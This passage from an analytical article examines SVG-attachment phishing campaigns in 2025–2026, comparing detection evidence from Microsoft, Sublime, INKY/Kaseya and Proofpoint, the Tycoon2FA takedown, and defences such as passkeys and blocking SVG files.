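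Microsoft also argues that AI can make an attack easier to detect, because AI-generated obfuscation often has verbose names, redundant logic and unnatural encoding that a filter can learn to look for. This is plausible, but none of the three is among the signals Microsoft credits with the block. Verbose names and redundant logic are also poor evidence of malice. Legitimate programmers use LLMs too, so a filter that penalised these traits would flag a lot of harmless code. Unnatural encoding is more useful because it is suspicious whether a person or a model wrote it.

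Sublime relied much more on the code to detect the closely matching file. Rickard listed eleven of the main signals, and seven came from inside the script or drawing.

| Kind of evidence | Microsoft's signals | Sublime's signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and message | Self-addressed email with targets in Bcc | First-time sender, failed sender authentication, sender and subject that did not suit the recipient |
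| File type | SVG named like a PDF | SVG labelled as HTML |
| Code | Presence of obfuscation | Several layers of obfuscation, dense financial terms, invisible drawing, delayed start, stored key, many constants, payload built after delivery |
| Destination | Known phishing domain, tracking and fingerprinting | None listed |

Sublime's list supports Microsoft's point about artifacts, since several of the signals came from the disguise. It also shows that a filter can catch this kind of file without recognising the destination. But a developer could easily remove some of these signals from the template by deleting the delay or the surplus constants, or by replacing the word list.

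Checking for failed sender authentication might not have helped in Microsoft's case. Sender authentication tests whether a message comes from a server the domain's owner has approved. The August attackers used a genuine business account, so their emails probably passed.

### One success without a miss rate

Microsoft chose to publish a case in which its product worked. It did not say how many similar files Defender had let through, and it could not have written about a campaign that nobody detected. The case shows that Defender could stop an attack of this kind, but not how often it does.

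Defender misses some attacks. In a benchmark covering February to April 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats than the next-best competing gateway it tested, a type of product that filters mail before delivery. It also reported that filters added behind Defender improved detection of malicious messages by only 0.13% on average.

Figures from Proofpoint, a competitor of Microsoft, are much less favorable. Its report *Seeing the Full Picture* (2026) used 696 customer assessments from July 2025 to April 2026. In the median assessment, 27.1% of the threats Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft. The report put Microsoft's misses at 408 advanced threats per 1,000 users a year, fewer than Google's 505 but more than Cisco's 238.

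Much of the gap comes from what each company counts. A filter behind Defender can add little if Defender has already removed most of the malicious mail, whereas Proofpoint counts only threats that its own product recognised. Proofpoint's sample came from organisations that were testing its product and may have been unhappy with their existing protection. Both companies sell filters, and neither gives separate results for SVG files or AI-written code. The only finding common to both sets of figures is that some malicious mail gets past Defender.

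### The voicemail campaign of 2026

The summer 2026 campaign with the biology-themed code provides more direct evidence about SVG files. INKY, Kaseya's email filter, detected 26,589 of the campaign's messages at 5,527 organisations. The emails posed as internal voicemail notices, and nearly all the subject lines included the part of the recipient's address before the @ sign. The attackers declared the SVG attachments as plain text to fool scanners that trust the declared type.

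Microsoft's software adds a spam confidence level, or SCL, to each message it processes. Kaseya reported that 19,994 of the messages (75%) had an SCL of 0 or 1, which it interpreted as "not spam", and 4,777 (18%) had an SCL of 5, which means spam. It did not give scores for the remaining 7%. INKY flagged "100%" of the campaign.

The 100% figure doesn't measure INKY's accuracy, because the campaign's total includes only messages that INKY detected. Kaseya also competes with Microsoft's filter, so it had a reason to publish the comparison.

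The SCL figures are more informative, but an SCL is only part of Defender's verdict. Chenard (2026), in *What is the spam confidence level (SCL) in Microsoft 365?*, quotes Microsoft's current guidance that for cloud mailboxes the value "doesn't determine the action taken on the message". Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* explains that phishing, spoofing and dangerous attachments have their own codes in a separate category field. Kaseya did not report those codes, where the messages ended up, or how many of the organisations paid for Defender for Office 365, which has checks that Microsoft's basic email protection lacks.

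Customers' own settings could explain some of the low scores. An administrator can set a rule that skips Microsoft's spam filtering for certain messages, and Chenard notes that these may then receive a 0 or 1. According to Microsoft's instructions for administrators, if mail passes through another company's filter first, such a rule can let through even messages that Microsoft has identified as high-confidence phishing. Different settings might also explain why one template received different scores in different mailboxes, which Kaseya found striking.

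The 75% still matters. A Microsoft employee, alexhudish, wrote in *Email Protection Basics in Microsoft 365* (2022) that an SCL of 1 meant the software had found a message clean and that the message would most likely be in the inbox. Microsoft has since changed the role of the score, but a low value on thousands of phishing emails probably means that its spam filter failed to recognise many of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Voicemail SVG Attachments Fuel Large-Scale Phishing Campaign* (2026) overstated the result in saying that native filtering "Missed Most Messages", because nobody published the final verdicts.

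INKY's detections relied on the same broad kinds of evidence as Microsoft's in 2025. It detected a suspicious attachment and a fake voicemail notice in every message, and a forged internal sender in 95%. This kind of evidence can therefore expose an obfuscated attack, as Microsoft argued, but the low SCLs suggest that Microsoft's own software does not always use it well. Kaseya did not say that AI had written the code.

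### How common SVG phishing is

The August 2025 campaign came just after SVG phishing peaked. SVG files made up 23% of the malicious email payloads Microsoft detected in July 2025. Their share had fallen to about 7% by the second quarter of 2026, although the accompanying chart gives 8%. Most phishing emails do not carry a malicious file. In the first quarter of 2026, 78% of email threats relied on links, and by March only 13% used malicious payloads.

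Microsoft connects the decline in SVG files to Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit that had favoured the format. Customers could rent the kit from $120 for ten days or $350 for a month, according to Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026). In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies disrupted the servers it depended on. Phishing messages linked to the kit fell 92%, from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026.

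The takedown did not cause all of that drop. Volume had already fallen by 54% between December and January, possibly because of the holidays and an earlier action against RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon2FA customers used to send email. It then rose by 44% in February. Microsoft's monthly figures still imply a fall of about 86% from February to June. Losing its servers disrupted the kit far more than any improvement in decoding SVG files is likely to have.

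A later SVG phishing campaign sent more than 1.2 million messages to over 53,000 organisations in 23 countries between 23 and 25 February 2026, shortly before the takedown. The lures included pension updates, overdue invoices and voice messages, and each SVG file's name contained the recipient's email address, encoded in Base64. According to Microsoft, the files fetched their content from only three web addresses, then showed a CAPTCHA and a fake sign-in page. A filter that checked for those three addresses could have detected the attack however the attackers disguised the code. Microsoft did not say how many of the messages reached an inbox.

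The use of SVG files also showed signs of recovering by the summer. Their share of phishing attacks that used a CAPTCHA rose from 5% in April to 26% in June. The total number of these attacks fell from 8.2 million to 2.2 million over the same period, so the number using SVG files rose much less, from roughly 410,000 to 570,000.

Phishing that used a CAPTCHA then recovered in the third quarter, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), published on 5 November. Microsoft counted 7.3 billion email phishing threats in the quarter, down from 7.6 billion in the previous one, but September's total was 41% higher than August's, as THE Journal's *Phishing Threats Totaled 7.3 Billion in Q3 2026* (2026) reported. Microsoft also warned about customers' security overrides, which let mail skip some checks, after attackers exploited them by imitating familiar business services.

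### Defences for when a filter misses

Phishing-resistant sign-in gives the best protection against the kind of attack Microsoft suspected. A passkey or hardware security key works only with the genuine site's address, so a fake page receives nothing the attacker can reuse. Ordinary two-step verification is weaker because kits such as Tycoon2FA pass the victim's password and one-time code to the real site as the victim types them, then steal the session token that keeps the user signed in. Microsoft recommends requiring phishing-resistant methods for critical applications, but this protects an account only if attackers cannot sign in with a password and code instead.

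Kaseya, like CERT.at in 2025, also suggests blocking SVG attachments. A blocking rule has to inspect the file's contents, because one that checked only the extension would have missed Rickard's ".html" file, and one that relied on the declared type would have missed the voicemail attachments. Attackers can also switch formats. PDFs carried 63% of CAPTCHA phishing in April 2026 but only 22% in June.

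Other defences depend on someone identifying the attack later. Microsoft's zero-hour auto purge removes delivered messages once the company learns they are malicious, although a recipient may already have opened them. Safe Links rechecks the links in an email when someone clicks them, but it probably would not have helped in August 2025, because the script built the address inside the browser. A browser that blocks known phishing sites could have stopped the redirect, since Microsoft already knew the domain.

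Passkeys do not stop every attack that starts with an email. They cannot prevent an SVG file from leading to malware, as in the Austrian campaign. They also do little against device-code phishing, which EvilTokens supported. In this method, the victim enters the attacker's code on a genuine sign-in page and so approves the attacker's device. Organisations that do not need device-code sign-in can turn it off.
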